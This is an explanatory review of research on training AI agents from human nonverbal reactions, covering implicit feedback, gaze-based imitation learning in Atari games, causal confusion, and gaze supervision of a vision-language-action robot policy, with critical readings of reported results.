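# Gaze, facial expressions and other nonverbal reactions as feedback for training AI agents

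## What are nonverbal reactions as feedback, and how can an agent learn from them?

Nonverbal reactions are the looks, facial movements, head movements and changes of voice that people produce while they watch or use an AI agent. They become feedback when researchers record them and turn them into training signals. An agent is any system that picks actions one after another, such as a robot arm or a program that plays a video game. People give most training signals deliberately, by pressing a button, rating an answer or demonstrating the task. Reactions take no extra effort, since people frown at a clumsy machine even when no one is recording them.

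Suppose a person watches a robot arm lift a cup, tilt it too far and drop it. A camera captures the person's raised brows, parted lips and head jerking back. An eye tracker, a device that estimates where the eyes point, shows that their gaze rested on the cup's handle, jumped to the gripper and then followed the cup to the floor. A microphone picks up an "oh", higher and louder than their usual speech. The person didn't mean these reactions as signals to the robot, but the recordings contain information about what went wrong and roughly when.

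### Policy, reward, advantage and imitation

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Reward is a number for how good an outcome or action was, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the robot earns +1 when the cup reaches the shelf and −1 when it breaks, a grip on the handle that works nine times in ten has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A grip on the rim that works four times in ten has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A robot that uses each grip half the time averages 0.3.

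Advantage is how much better one action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the total reward expected after action a in situation s, and V is the total expected from that situation if the agent follows its policy. The handle grip has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If training leads the robot to choose the handle nine times in ten, its average rises to 0.7 and the handle grip's advantage shrinks to 0.1, although the grip works as well as before.

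The difference between reward and advantage matters because people's judgements seem to be closer to advantage. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the last round, every participant saw the same mediocre detour and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The average rating for the first step was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had earlier taken the best route. These ratings were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show whether facial or vocal reactions follow the same pattern. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, examined this question for the voice, but they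 measured advantage against the best possible policy, so no action could score above zero.

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy recorded human demonstrations and needs no reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the human's action from what the human saw. Zhang and colleagues describe its main weakness as compounding errors. A small error carries the agent into a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where its next prediction is worse. Developers also commonly use imitation to train vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements.

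### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a button press, a rating or a spoken correction. Implicit feedback is information about how well an agent is doing, inferred from reactions that were not meant to teach it. The distinction comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. According to the review *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), people who give implicit feedback are pursuing their own task rather than helping the system, and may not know that the system uses their behaviour. A robot-learning researcher interviewed by Robohub gave the example of someone moving aside an object that a robot has just handed over, which implies that it was the wrong object at that moment.

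Whether a reaction is implicit or explicit feedback depends largely on what the experimenter tells people. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, told participants only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes" and tied their pay to the agent's score. The participants therefore had a stake in the result and little reason to perform for the camera. Knierim and colleagues, by contrast, told speakers that the agent would listen to how they spoke, and asked them to talk as if to a two-year-old. The words "yes" and "no" in that study are explicit feedback, while the prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech) falls somewhere between explicit and implicit.

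Some authors use "implicit" for the meaning of a person's silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues argued in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a missing response can be as informative as a given one, and they built learning algorithms on the idea in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015). If a dog trainer gives treats and never scolds, a withheld treat signals a mistake. If the trainer only scolds, silence signals approval. In two online studies covering 227 training sessions, 125 followed the treats-only pattern, 93 mixed reward and punishment, 6 relied on punishment and 3 contained little feedback of any kind. If a trainer stays silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, silence is nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one, leaving aside the trainer's own misjudgements. This inference still concerns someone who is teaching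 on purpose, and a person who winces at a broken cup is not trying to teach.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) also uses the term "implicit feedback" for decoded brain signals, and *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses it for cues in a user's next message to a language model, such as "no" or "undo".

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions drawn from a survey of 141 papers. It classes both gaze and bodily reactions as unintentional, implicit in form, continuous in value, about behaviour the person actually observed, and normally a supplement to some other training signal. By contrast, a choice between two chatbot answers, the usual feedback for language models, is intentional, explicit and binary. Intent and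 form are separate dimensions, so a spoken complaint to a household robot counts as intentional but implicit, because software must interpret the words to get a number. In the paper's formal scheme, a translation step turns a raw measurement into a feedback value and a target, which is the piece of behaviour that the value concerns. This step is trivial for a button press, but a grimace requires a statistical model to find both the value and the target. Reactions rank low on the paper's scale of human effort, but Cui and colleagues expect them to carry less information per minute than explicit feedback. Candon, in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, therefore studies how robots can learn from both together.

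### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues call the general problem "learning from implicit human feedback". They model it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning, but with the reward hidden from the agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | Every situation that can arise, including the person's condition as well as the task's | Where the cup and arm are; what the person expects |
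| A | The actions open to the agent | Grip the handle, grip the rim, let go |
| T | The probability of each next situation, given the present one and the action | How often a rim grip ends in a fall |
| Rᴴ | The person's reward function, which the agent never sees | How much the person minds a broken cup or a slow delivery |
| Xᴴ | The set of possible recordings of the person | Face video, gaze points, sound |
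| Ξ | The observation function: the probability of each recording, given what the agent did and what the person values | How likely a wince is after a drop |
| d₀ | The probability of each starting situation | Where the cup stands at first |
| γ | The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks the weight of later rewards | A breakage ten steps ahead counts for less than one now |

The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under Rᴴ. Cui and colleagues compare this problem with a partially observable decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole situation. Here the agent cannot see what the person wants.

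The observation function predicts reactions from values and behaviour, but a learner needs to infer values from reactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who mind broken cups wince at 60% of drops and people who don't mind wince at 15%. If the robot starts with even odds between the two, a single wince raises the probability that this person minds to 80%. In practice the agent doesn't have those percentages, so Cui and colleagues train a reaction mapping, a model that takes recorded human reactions and predicts a task quantity such as reward. They fit it on a task whose rewards they know, with observers whose pay depends on the score, and then apply it where the rewards are unknown. They can carry it over to a different task because its input excludes the task's situation and the agent's action. In their test with observers of a simulated taxi, it ranked outcomes better than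 chance.

The formulation assumes that the person's reward function stays fixed, but their reactions can still change because they also depend on what the person has come to expect of the agent. Someone who gasps at the first dropped cup may only sigh at the fifth. A harder problem is that the person may be reacting to something other than the agent. In the study by Cui and colleagues, observers sat in an isolated room with their attention on the agent, whereas someone in a real kitchen may be wincing at a phone call. Cui and colleagues also point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, so a fixed mapping from expressions to rewards won't work.

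### What a learner can use a reaction for

Gaze can guide a learner towards the parts of a scene that matter. If demonstrators look at a cup's handle before they grasp the cup, a network can learn to give that part of the image more weight, a method called attention supervision. Zhang and colleagues treat attention as a form of guidance separate from evaluation, because it doesn't judge the agent's actions. This guidance typically comes from the person performing the task.

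Reactions can also be used to evaluate the agent's actions, which is the purpose of the reaction mapping. This use requires the most from the signal, because it must provide a value with the right sign, and preferably the right size, for the right action.

Using reactions as an alarm is less demanding, because the robot only needs to detect that something has gone wrong and can then stop or ask for help. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports smiles and nods after correct robot behaviour, and frowns and averted gaze after errors, among people teaching a robot by demonstration. Participants differed noticeably in how expressive they were, and some reacted in ways that made approval hard to distinguish from disapproval.

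### From recordings to numbers

An eye tracker records a stream of gaze points. Software groups them into fixations, short periods in which the eyes rest on one place, and uses these to build a gaze map, an image-shaped grid that shows how much the person looked at each region. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) blurred each fixation with a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation was one degree of visual angle, about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. It then trained a network to predict these maps from the game screen, so that methods that need gaze while the agent is playing could run without a person present. Gaze maps also depend on the equipment. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that the device people use to control a robot changes where they look: devices that more strongly restrict their view or movement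 draw their eyes towards checking the controls.

For faces, the usual unit is the facial action unit, one coded movement such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the lip corners. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that finds the face in each image, locates landmark points on it, and combines these with a general description of the face's appearance. From these it estimates action units, the horizontal and vertical angle of each eye, and one of eight emotions, in real time on ordinary hardware. The emotion labels, unlike the action units, are interpretations of movements. They also matter legally, because EU law defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data.

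Cui and colleagues used the toolkit's predecessor on video at 30 frames a second and kept the action units and the head pose (position and rotation). Because the camera sits in a different place each time, they subtracted a running average of the pose. They then used a Fourier transform to split the movement in the most recent 50 frames into its frequencies, so that the rhythm of a nod or a shake stood out.

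Sound takes the fewest steps. Knierim and colleagues used speech recognition to find each "yes" and "no", estimated pitch as the fundamental frequency of the voice, and computed two further quantities from the N sound samples x₁ … x_N in the word:

- energy = (x₁² + … + x_N²) / N
- loudness = (|x₁| + … + |x_N|) / N

This loudness is measured at the microphone, so it rises when a speaker leans in. Voices also differ, so each speaker first read a short paragraph aloud to provide a baseline. The researchers multiplied every value by +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", which turns a loud "no" into a large negative number.

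### Timing

A nonverbal reaction comes without a label for the event that caused it. Even deliberate feedback is delayed, by about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made some 6 to 24 more decisions before the trainer's response registered. Their algorithm credits the feedback to the decision a fixed number of steps back and gives earlier decisions progressively less credit.

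The timing of spontaneous reactions varies more, and they can come before or after an event. When Cui and colleagues marked the start of each gesture in their recordings, reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. People can see a fall coming and wince while the cup is still in the gripper. An algorithm that links reactions only to earlier events would attribute that wince to whatever the robot did just before. Some facial movements also last less than half a second, so a coarse recording can miss them.

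In practice, the designer chooses a window of time around each event and feeds everything in it to the model. A wide window catches more of the reaction, but if events come close together, it also catches reactions to neighbouring ones. Any time the window extends past the event delays the estimate by the same amount. Cui and colleagues used an automated search to choose a window within the range they had observed. The best one began at the event and lasted twelve slices of merged video frames, although the head-movement measure also drew on earlier frames. That choice was based on 17 participants and one game. For a robot arm that sorted cans, the researchers judged the window too short because people seemed to react to a whole pick-and-place movement rather than to each motor command, so they averaged the model's scores over the entire movement.

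## How does a demonstrator's gaze train an agent that learns by imitation?

Gaze during a demonstration is easier to match to an action than a wince is, because an eye tracker can record where people look while they choose each action. Each moment of the recording then includes an image, an action and the place in the image where the person was looking. Behavioural cloning uses only the image and the action, which can leave the reason for the action unclear. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, a submarine may have one enemy to its left and an identical enemy above it. If the player moves up, the frame and the keypress don't show which enemy prompted the move, but the player's gaze, resting on the upper enemy, does. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why gaze should help an agent that copies people.

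### The Atari-HEAD recordings

Much of this research uses Atari games, and several studies draw on the same dataset, *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). It covers 117 hours of play by four amateur players on 20 games, with 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable gaze samples. The eye tracker took 1,000 samples a second, with an average error of 0.40 degrees, or about half a centimetre on the screen. Players rested for at least 15 minutes after every 15 minutes of play.

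Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, and people need about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so a keypress responds to what was on screen 15 to 18 frames earlier. In one Breakout example, the player moved the paddle left 287 milliseconds after seeing the ball. The player lost a life, and the recording paired "left" with the wrong image. In Atari-HEAD, the game therefore waits at every frame until the player presses a key, and runs at 20 frames a second while the player holds one down. Players used the extra time when they needed it, spending one fixation and 217 milliseconds on a simple frame of Frostbite but a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds on a crowded one.

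The pauses give cleaner data, but an operator can't pause the world while controlling a real machine. Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations* and recorded their drone pilot in real time.

Networks that predict gaze maps are usually scored by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the network gives a higher value to a spot where the person looked than to one where they didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average on Atari-HEAD was 0.971. In the AGIL experiments, training on one 15-minute session was enough to score above 0.94 in seven of eight games. Predictions in those experiments were less accurate across people. The correlation between predicted and actual gaze maps averaged 0.478 when the network was tested on the person whose gaze had trained it, and 0.387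 when it was tested on someone else.

### Ways to put gaze into training

AGIL, short for attention-guided imitation learning, uses gaze as an extra input. One network predicts a gaze map from the game screen. A second network chooses the action using two pathways. One takes the ordinary image, and the other takes the image multiplied by the gaze map, so that only the regions a person would look at stay bright. The network averages the two pathways and predicts one of 18 joystick actions. The ordinary pathway is there because players also act on things they remember but are no longer looking at.

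The original test used three players and eight games. Accuracy in predicting the player's action rose most in games with several things to watch, from 46.0% to 61.6% in Seaquest and from 54.6% to 70.6% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Freeway it stayed at about 96%. Gains in game score ranged from 3.4% in Freeway, where plain cloning already came close to the maximum, to 1,144% in Breakout, where the score rose from 1.6 to 19.9. On the 20 games of Atari-HEAD, the average gain was 115%, and AGIL raised the score in all but one game. Breakout accounted for about half of that average, and the other 19 games averaged about 61%.

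Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020), in *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, argued that a learner should not use gaze all the time, since people sometimes rest their eyes on an object without attending to it. They added a gate, a small network that either passes on the predicted gaze map or blocks it. In Breakout, the gate stayed shut while the ball moved away from the paddle and opened as it came back. Across six games it opened on fewer than 40% of frames, and in Seaquest on only about 7%. But their network predicted players' actions better than AGIL in only two of the six games. They attributed this to the gate's extra parameters and added that accuracy is a poor guide to score, because several actions may be equally good in a given frame. The Atari-HEAD results support the second point. In Breakout, a 1% gain in accuracy came with the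 1,138% gain in score, while in Space Invaders a 9% gain in accuracy came with a score gain of less than half a percent.

Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Gaze-modulated dropout, which Chen and colleagues developed for simulated driving, switches off units near the estimated gaze point less often than units far from it, so the network can rely more on the nearby units. It needs predicted gaze during both training and use. According to the summary by Bera and colleagues, it cut errors in predicting the steering angle on unseen roads by about 24%, compared with 17% for a method that used gaze to modify the input image.

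Bera and colleagues trained a network to predict a pilot's gaze as well as the pilot's joystick commands. The network receives a simulated drone's camera images, depth images and motion readings, and outputs four joystick values and the two coordinates of the pilot's gaze. The training loss, which training tries to reduce, adds the squared errors of both outputs. The network predicts gaze so that the layers both outputs share learn features that locate what the pilot was looking at, and the gaze output is not used in flight.

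The task was to find a yellow truck in a forest and fly to within five metres of it. The researchers trained on 180 demonstrations and tested on 20 new pairs of starting points, with six training runs for each method. The drone reached the truck in 30.5% of flights with gaze and 16.8% without. The reported p-value of 0.0312 is the smallest that their two-sided test can give with six pairs, so gaze must have helped in all six runs. Collisions hardly changed, at 50.8% with gaze and 52.5% without. The researchers also concluded that the gaze-trained drone flew shorter paths, because a measure of path efficiency rose from 0.08 to 0.14. That conclusion is doubtful, because the success rate rose by about the same proportion, which would explain the higher efficiency if the average included failed flights.

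### The coverage-based gaze loss

*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* uses gaze only in training, as an extra loss term. The method applies to networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters and produce grids of activations showing how strongly each filter responds at each place. The researchers collapse the last such layer into a single grid and normalise it with a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. If g is the gaze map, also normalised, and f is the network's grid, the coverage-based gaze loss is

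CGL(g, f) = Σ gᵢ · log(gᵢ / fᵢ), summed over all cells i of the image.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. (The paper adds a tiny constant to both maps to avoid dividing by zero.) For behavioural cloning, the full loss on each frame is

(1 − α) · (−log of the probability the network gives to the player's action) + α · CGL(g, f).

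The weight α sets how much gaze counts. The researchers tried seven values from 0.01 to 0.9 and list the amount of tuning as a limitation of the method.

Take an image with four cells, where the player looked equally at the first two, so g = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The loss depends on the network's grid as follows, using natural logarithms:

| Network's grid f | Loss |
|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
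| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.22 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0 |

Suppose the network gives the player's action a probability of 0.6 and α is 0.1. The full loss is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.69 ≈ 0.53 with the uniform grid, and it falls to 0.46 with a perfect match to the gaze map.

The paper claims that the loss carries no penalty for activations where the demonstrator did not look, and presents this as an advantage because people also use things they remember or notice without looking at them. The claim is true only in the narrow sense that cells with g = 0 add nothing to the sum and the loss doesn't depend on how the network divides its weight among them. This is why the first two rows of the table give the same value. But f must sum to 1, so any weight on unfixated cells leaves less for the fixated ones. If the network places a share u of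 its weight on unfixated cells and divides the rest in proportion to gaze, the loss is −ln(1 − u), which is 0.11 for a tenth of the weight, 0.22 for a fifth and 0.69 for half.

Each training step changes a cell's activation before the softmax in proportion to g − f. With the uniform grid, that raises the two fixated cells by 0.25 units and lowers the two unfixated cells by the same amount, so the loss suppresses unfixated regions as strongly as it promotes fixated ones. According to the paper, forcing the network to attend in proportion to gaze would be more restrictive, yet this loss reaches zero only when f equals g. A grid of (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), which covers only the two fixated cells, incurs the same loss as a grid with a fifth of its weight on unfixated cells. In practice the loss may be less restrictive, because it acts on the collapsed grid, and a filter that contributes little to that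 grid can still carry information about the rest of the screen.

### The gains over 20 games

The researchers added the loss to ordinary behavioural cloning, behavioural cloning from observation, and T-REX. Behavioural cloning from observation learns from recordings that show the screen but not the keypresses. It first explores alone to learn which action produces which change on the screen, then infers the player's actions and copies them. T-REX receives demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a network to assign more total reward to the better of any two. A reinforcement learning agent then learns to play by maximising that reward.

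Averaged over the 20 Atari-HEAD games, the reported gains in score are 95% for cloning, 343% for cloning from observation and 390% for T-REX. Each comes from a different amount of data: 15, 300 and 30 minutes of play respectively. In each case that is the amount with the larger gain of the two that the researchers reported. The scores for individual games show how much depends on a single game in each average:

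| Learner | Reported average gain | Game with the largest gain | Average without that game | Median game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 15 minutes | 95% | Montezuma's Revenge, 100 to 1,200 | 42% | 47% |
| Cloning from observation, 300 minutes | 343% | Centipede, 184 to 8,391 | 101% | 11% |
| T-REX, 30 minutes | 390% | Frostbite, 1 to 37 | 177% | 71% |

A rise from 1 point to 37 in Frostbite counts as a gain of more than 3,500%, although plain cloning scored 1,628 in the same game with half as much data. The researchers left out games where the score rose from zero, because the percentage gain is undefined, and noted that this understates the effect. The omitted gains include T-REX's rise from 0 to 2,660 in Road Runner, but also a rise from 0 to 0.07 in Freeway.

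The evidence is strongest for ordinary cloning. Gaze improved scores in 19 of 20 games with 15 minutes of data, and in all 20 with 300 minutes, by a median of 57%. Oddly, though, plain cloning scored lower with 300 minutes of data than with 15 in eight of the games, including a fall from 1,575 to 694 in Alien. Some of the improvement from gaze may therefore have come from correcting a weakness in that particular training set-up.

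Cloning from observation gives the weakest evidence that gaze helps. To test whether gaze offers more than simple motion does, the researchers replaced the gaze map with a map of what had changed between frames. With 300 minutes of data, the average gain was 343% with gaze and 213% with motion, but the difference comes from one game, Centipede. In the other 15 games where the gaze loss, the motion loss and gaze-modulated dropout all have a defined gain, the averages are 115%, 115% and 113% respectively. Several agents also got exactly the same score in all 30 test episodes. Both the gaze version and the motion version scored 2,770 every time in Name This Game and 210 every time in Ms. Pac-Man. An agent that repeats a fixed pattern whatever is on the screen would produce scores like these, so the gains in those games are probably poor evidence about the effect of attention.

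### The comparison with AGIL

AGIL's second pathway makes its network larger, which may improve performance even without gaze. The study that introduced the coverage-based loss tested this by feeding the ordinary image into both pathways. With 300 minutes of data, the average improvement over plain cloning was 28% for this gaze-free network, 52% for AGIL, and 86% for the coverage-based loss, which used the smaller network. More than half of AGIL's gain could therefore come from its extra parameters. With 15 minutes of data, however, the gaze-free network gained only 1% and AGIL gained 10%, so size explains little of AGIL's gain there.

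The paper also attributes part of AGIL's advantage to its use of gaze during play. The two-pathway test can't measure how large that part is because it removes gaze from both training and play.

The researchers stress the comparison at 15 minutes, where the coverage-based loss gained 95% against AGIL's 10%, because demonstrations are expensive to collect. Montezuma's Revenge also widens this gap, since AGIL scored zero there and the coverage-based loss scored 1,200. Without that game the gains are 42% and 16%, a useful but much smaller lead. The coverage-based loss did better than AGIL in 15 of the 20 games. AGIL's average also fell from 115% in the Atari-HEAD paper to 52% on the same recordings, although Ruohan Zhang was an author of both studies.

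### Causal confusion

An agent that copies people may learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, a problem called causal confusion. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an example adapted from de Haan and colleagues (2019). A car's dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes, so a network trained on recordings from inside the car can predict braking almost perfectly by watching the indicator and ignoring the traffic lights. When that network drives, the indicator lights up only if the network has already braked, so the network may never start braking.

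Gaze should help because the driver looks at the traffic light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues formalize this argument. They divide the factors that shape an image into causal ones, which a good driver needs, and confounding ones, such as the indicator. A policy is robust if changing the confounding factors doesn't change its actions. They assume that the driver's gaze depends only on the causal factors, and that the gaze map determines everything the network encodes about the image. The network's actions then depend only on the gaze map, and therefore only on the causal factors, so the policy is robust.

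Neither assumption holds exactly. Drivers glance at dashboards, and the researchers accept that experts can get distracted. A network that encoded only gaze would also lose information it needs to act well. Robustness alone is not enough, since a policy that always takes the same action is robust but useless. The argument therefore supports using gaze as an additional training signal alongside the imitation loss, rather than as a replacement for the image.

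The standard Atari test of whether an agent merely repeats the previous action prints the player's previous action on the screen. Players often hold the same direction for many frames, so the previous action predicts the next one well in the recordings. In experiments with the coverage-based loss, plain cloning lost 48% of its score on average in this test, and cloning with gaze lost 34%. The gaze-trained agent reportedly beat plain cloning by an average of 571% with the action printed on the screen. Most of that figure comes from one game, Hero, where plain cloning fell from 13,255 points to 110. Without Hero the average gain is 100%, and the median gain is 49%, about the same as the 47% without the printed action.

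### A retest with new recordings

Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated most of these comparisons with new data. Plain cloning had performed poorly on Atari-HEAD in their preliminary tests, and they suspected that the dataset's players were not good enough. That explanation is doubtful, because the players' scores matched or beat world records in eight of the 20 games. For the new data, the team recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 games at 10 to 20 frames a second, trained each method eight times per game, and tested every trained agent in 100 episodes. They tuned the settings of the older methods as well as their own.

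GABRIL also adds a loss term. It averages the size of the activations in the last convolutional layer, applies a softmax, and penalises the squared difference between the resulting map and the gaze map. This is meant to lower activations where the person didn't look. The coverage-based loss has the same effect, though it isn't described as doing so. The gaze map includes gaze from neighbouring frames, because players remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what they will need. In the Atari experiments, a frame's weight is multiplied by 0.7 for each step away from the current frame. Long fixations therefore show up strongly in the map and quick eye movements faintly.

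The average gains in score over plain cloning were:

| Method | How gaze enters | Ordinary games | Previous action on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra image channel | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Second pathway with a masked image | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Coverage-based loss | Extra loss term | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Bera and colleagues | Second prediction target | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Fewer units dropped near the gaze point | 9.6% | 17.9% |
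| OREO | No gaze; hides whole objects at random | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | Extra loss term | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | Both | 22.7% | 32.7% |

With 300 minutes of data, the coverage-based loss gave an average gain of 70% in the original study but about 2% in the retest. Both figures cover the same 11 games, so the choice of games doesn't explain the drop. Differences in the recordings, the networks and the strength of plain cloning could all have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Gaze-modulated dropout went from well behind the coverage-based loss to well ahead of it.

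The evidence for GABRIL's advantage comes from its developers' own experiment. The 179% figure in the paper's abstract is how much larger GABRIL's improvement was than that of other methods. GABRIL's scores rose by 13% on ordinary games, no more than with OREO, which doesn't use gaze. Gaze made a clearer difference on the altered games, where GABRIL gained 27% and OREO 11%. It reduced causal confusion but did not eliminate it. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL trained on frames with the printed action scored lower than plain cloning on ordinary frames. On ordinary frames, GABRIL did worse than plain cloning in three games.

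Not every demonstration needs gaze data. In Demon Attack and Seaquest, GABRIL still performed reasonably well when only 20% of the gaze data was available. Developers could add a small eye-tracked set to a larger collection of recordings made without eye tracking.

The researchers also tested driving in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They chose ten driving tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each, 71 minutes in all. GABRIL's driving score, which accounts for route completion, collisions and other faults, was 8.2% higher than plain cloning's on routes from the training data and 8.5% higher on routes with new combinations of weather and light. GABRIL also beat the other methods they compared, which did not include OREO because it was slow to train. The researchers trained only one model per method, so it's unclear how much of the difference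 would remain in a second training run.

Gaze maps also don't address one form of causal confusion. A driver's actions change slowly, so a network that sees several past frames can infer the last action from the car's motion and copy it. The misleading cue is spread over time, so no region of the image contains it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this the copycat problem and say their method isn't designed for it.

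### Gaze and reinforcement learning

When gaze is added to T-REX, a reinforcement learning method, it helps train the network that assigns rewards. The playing agent learns from those rewards by trial and error and sees no gaze data. Attention maps suggest how gaze affects the reward network. In Breakout, the network trained with gaze attended to the ball, as the player had, while the one trained without gaze did not. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player divided their attention between two places, but the gaze-trained network did not attend to both. With 30 minutes of data, the agent trained on that network's rewards scored 40% lower than the agent trained with plain T-REX.

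An agent that learns from the game's real score may find the important parts of the screen without human gaze data. Before designing their loss, the researchers compared human gaze in six games with the attention of agents trained by proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the same divergence as in the loss, where lower values mean that the agent attended more closely to what people looked at. Human gaze in each game best matched the agent trained on that game. The Breakout gaze maps scored 2.09 against the Breakout agent and between 3.80 and 11.13 against the others. The margin was sometimes slim, as in Phoenix, where gaze scored 3.55 against the Phoenix agent and 3.59 against the Ms. Pac-Man agent. The Breakout agent also attended to parts of the screen that the human gaze map left out, which is one reason the researchers wanted a loss that tolerates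 extra attention.

If agents learn to look where people look after enough practice, gaze should help mostly by reducing the practice they need. The AGIL experiments indirectly support this. A deep reinforcement learning agent that received as many frames as the imitation learners, between about 115,000 and 223,000 depending on the game, scored zero in Freeway, Enduro and Venture, where AGIL scored 30.6, 296 and 468. After 200 million frames, the reinforcement learner roughly matched AGIL in Freeway and Enduro, still trailed it in Venture, and was far ahead in Breakout, with 401 points to AGIL's 20. However, cloning without gaze also beat the reinforcement learner at equal data, so most of the reduction in training data came from the demonstrations, and gaze added to it.

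## Does gaze still help robot policies built on large pretrained models?

The Atari networks learned each game from scratch, so gaze could teach them what mattered on the screen. A vision-language-action model has already been trained on large collections of images, text and robot recordings, so it may be able to find a cup named in its instructions without human gaze. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaze still helps such a model, using a real two-armed robot.

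### How GazeAct recorded gaze

Twenty operators each recorded 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker, sorting cutlery and placing a syringe on a tray. This produced 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours of recordings. Operators controlled the robot remotely while watching its camera feed on a screen, and an eye tracker sampled their gaze 300 times a second. Because they watched the robot's own images, each gaze point corresponds to a place in an image that the policy also receives.

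The policy receives three camera views, one from each wrist and one from above, but the operators saw only one at a time. The researchers therefore had to estimate where the gaze point would fall in the other two. They used depth measurements to turn it into a point in space, projected that point into the other cameras, and corrected the result by matching small visual details between the images. Compared with locations an annotator marked by hand in 300 frames, the estimates were off by an average of 1.36 patches, the small squares into which the model divides an image. In a check on five tasks, the transfer worked for 79.4% of left-wrist images and 71.0% of right-wrist images. Where it failed, the researchers used the centre of the image as the target.

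### From gaze to a training signal

The method is a form of attention supervision, and it has four steps:

1. The researchers combine the gaze points from a short stretch of time into a gaze map.
2. They lay the model's grid of patches over the map, add up the gaze in each patch and divide by the total. This gives each patch j a share Gⱼ, and the shares sum to 1.
3. They read out the model's own attention from the last layer that combines words and images. The model compares a summary of the instruction with each patch, and a softmax turns the results into shares Sⱼ. These show how relevant the model treats each patch as being to the instruction.
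4. They add the divergence between the two sets of shares to the usual imitation loss, multiplied by a small weight λ:

loss = action loss + λ · Σ Gⱼ · log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ).

The coverage-based gaze loss uses the same divergence, but applies it to a map that doesn't depend on any instruction.

Suppose the model divides an image into 256 patches and the operator's gaze falls equally on four of them. If the model spreads its attention evenly over all 256, the divergence is ln 64 ≈ 4.16. If it splits half of its attention equally among those four, the divergence falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With the weight that worked best, 0.001, these divergences add only about 0.004 and 0.0007 to the loss.

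At run time the policy receives the usual images, instruction and joint positions, and needs no gaze data. *Gaze2Act* (2026), by contrast, uses a person's gaze at run time to indicate which object the robot should handle.

### Results on the robot and in simulation

Pani and colleagues trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, with and without the gaze term. They ran each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks. Half the trials used scenes like those in the recordings. In the other half, they moved objects, changed the appearance of nearby items or added unfamiliar items.

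| Trials | Success without gaze | Success with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Changed scenes | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| All | 48.1% | 58.6% |

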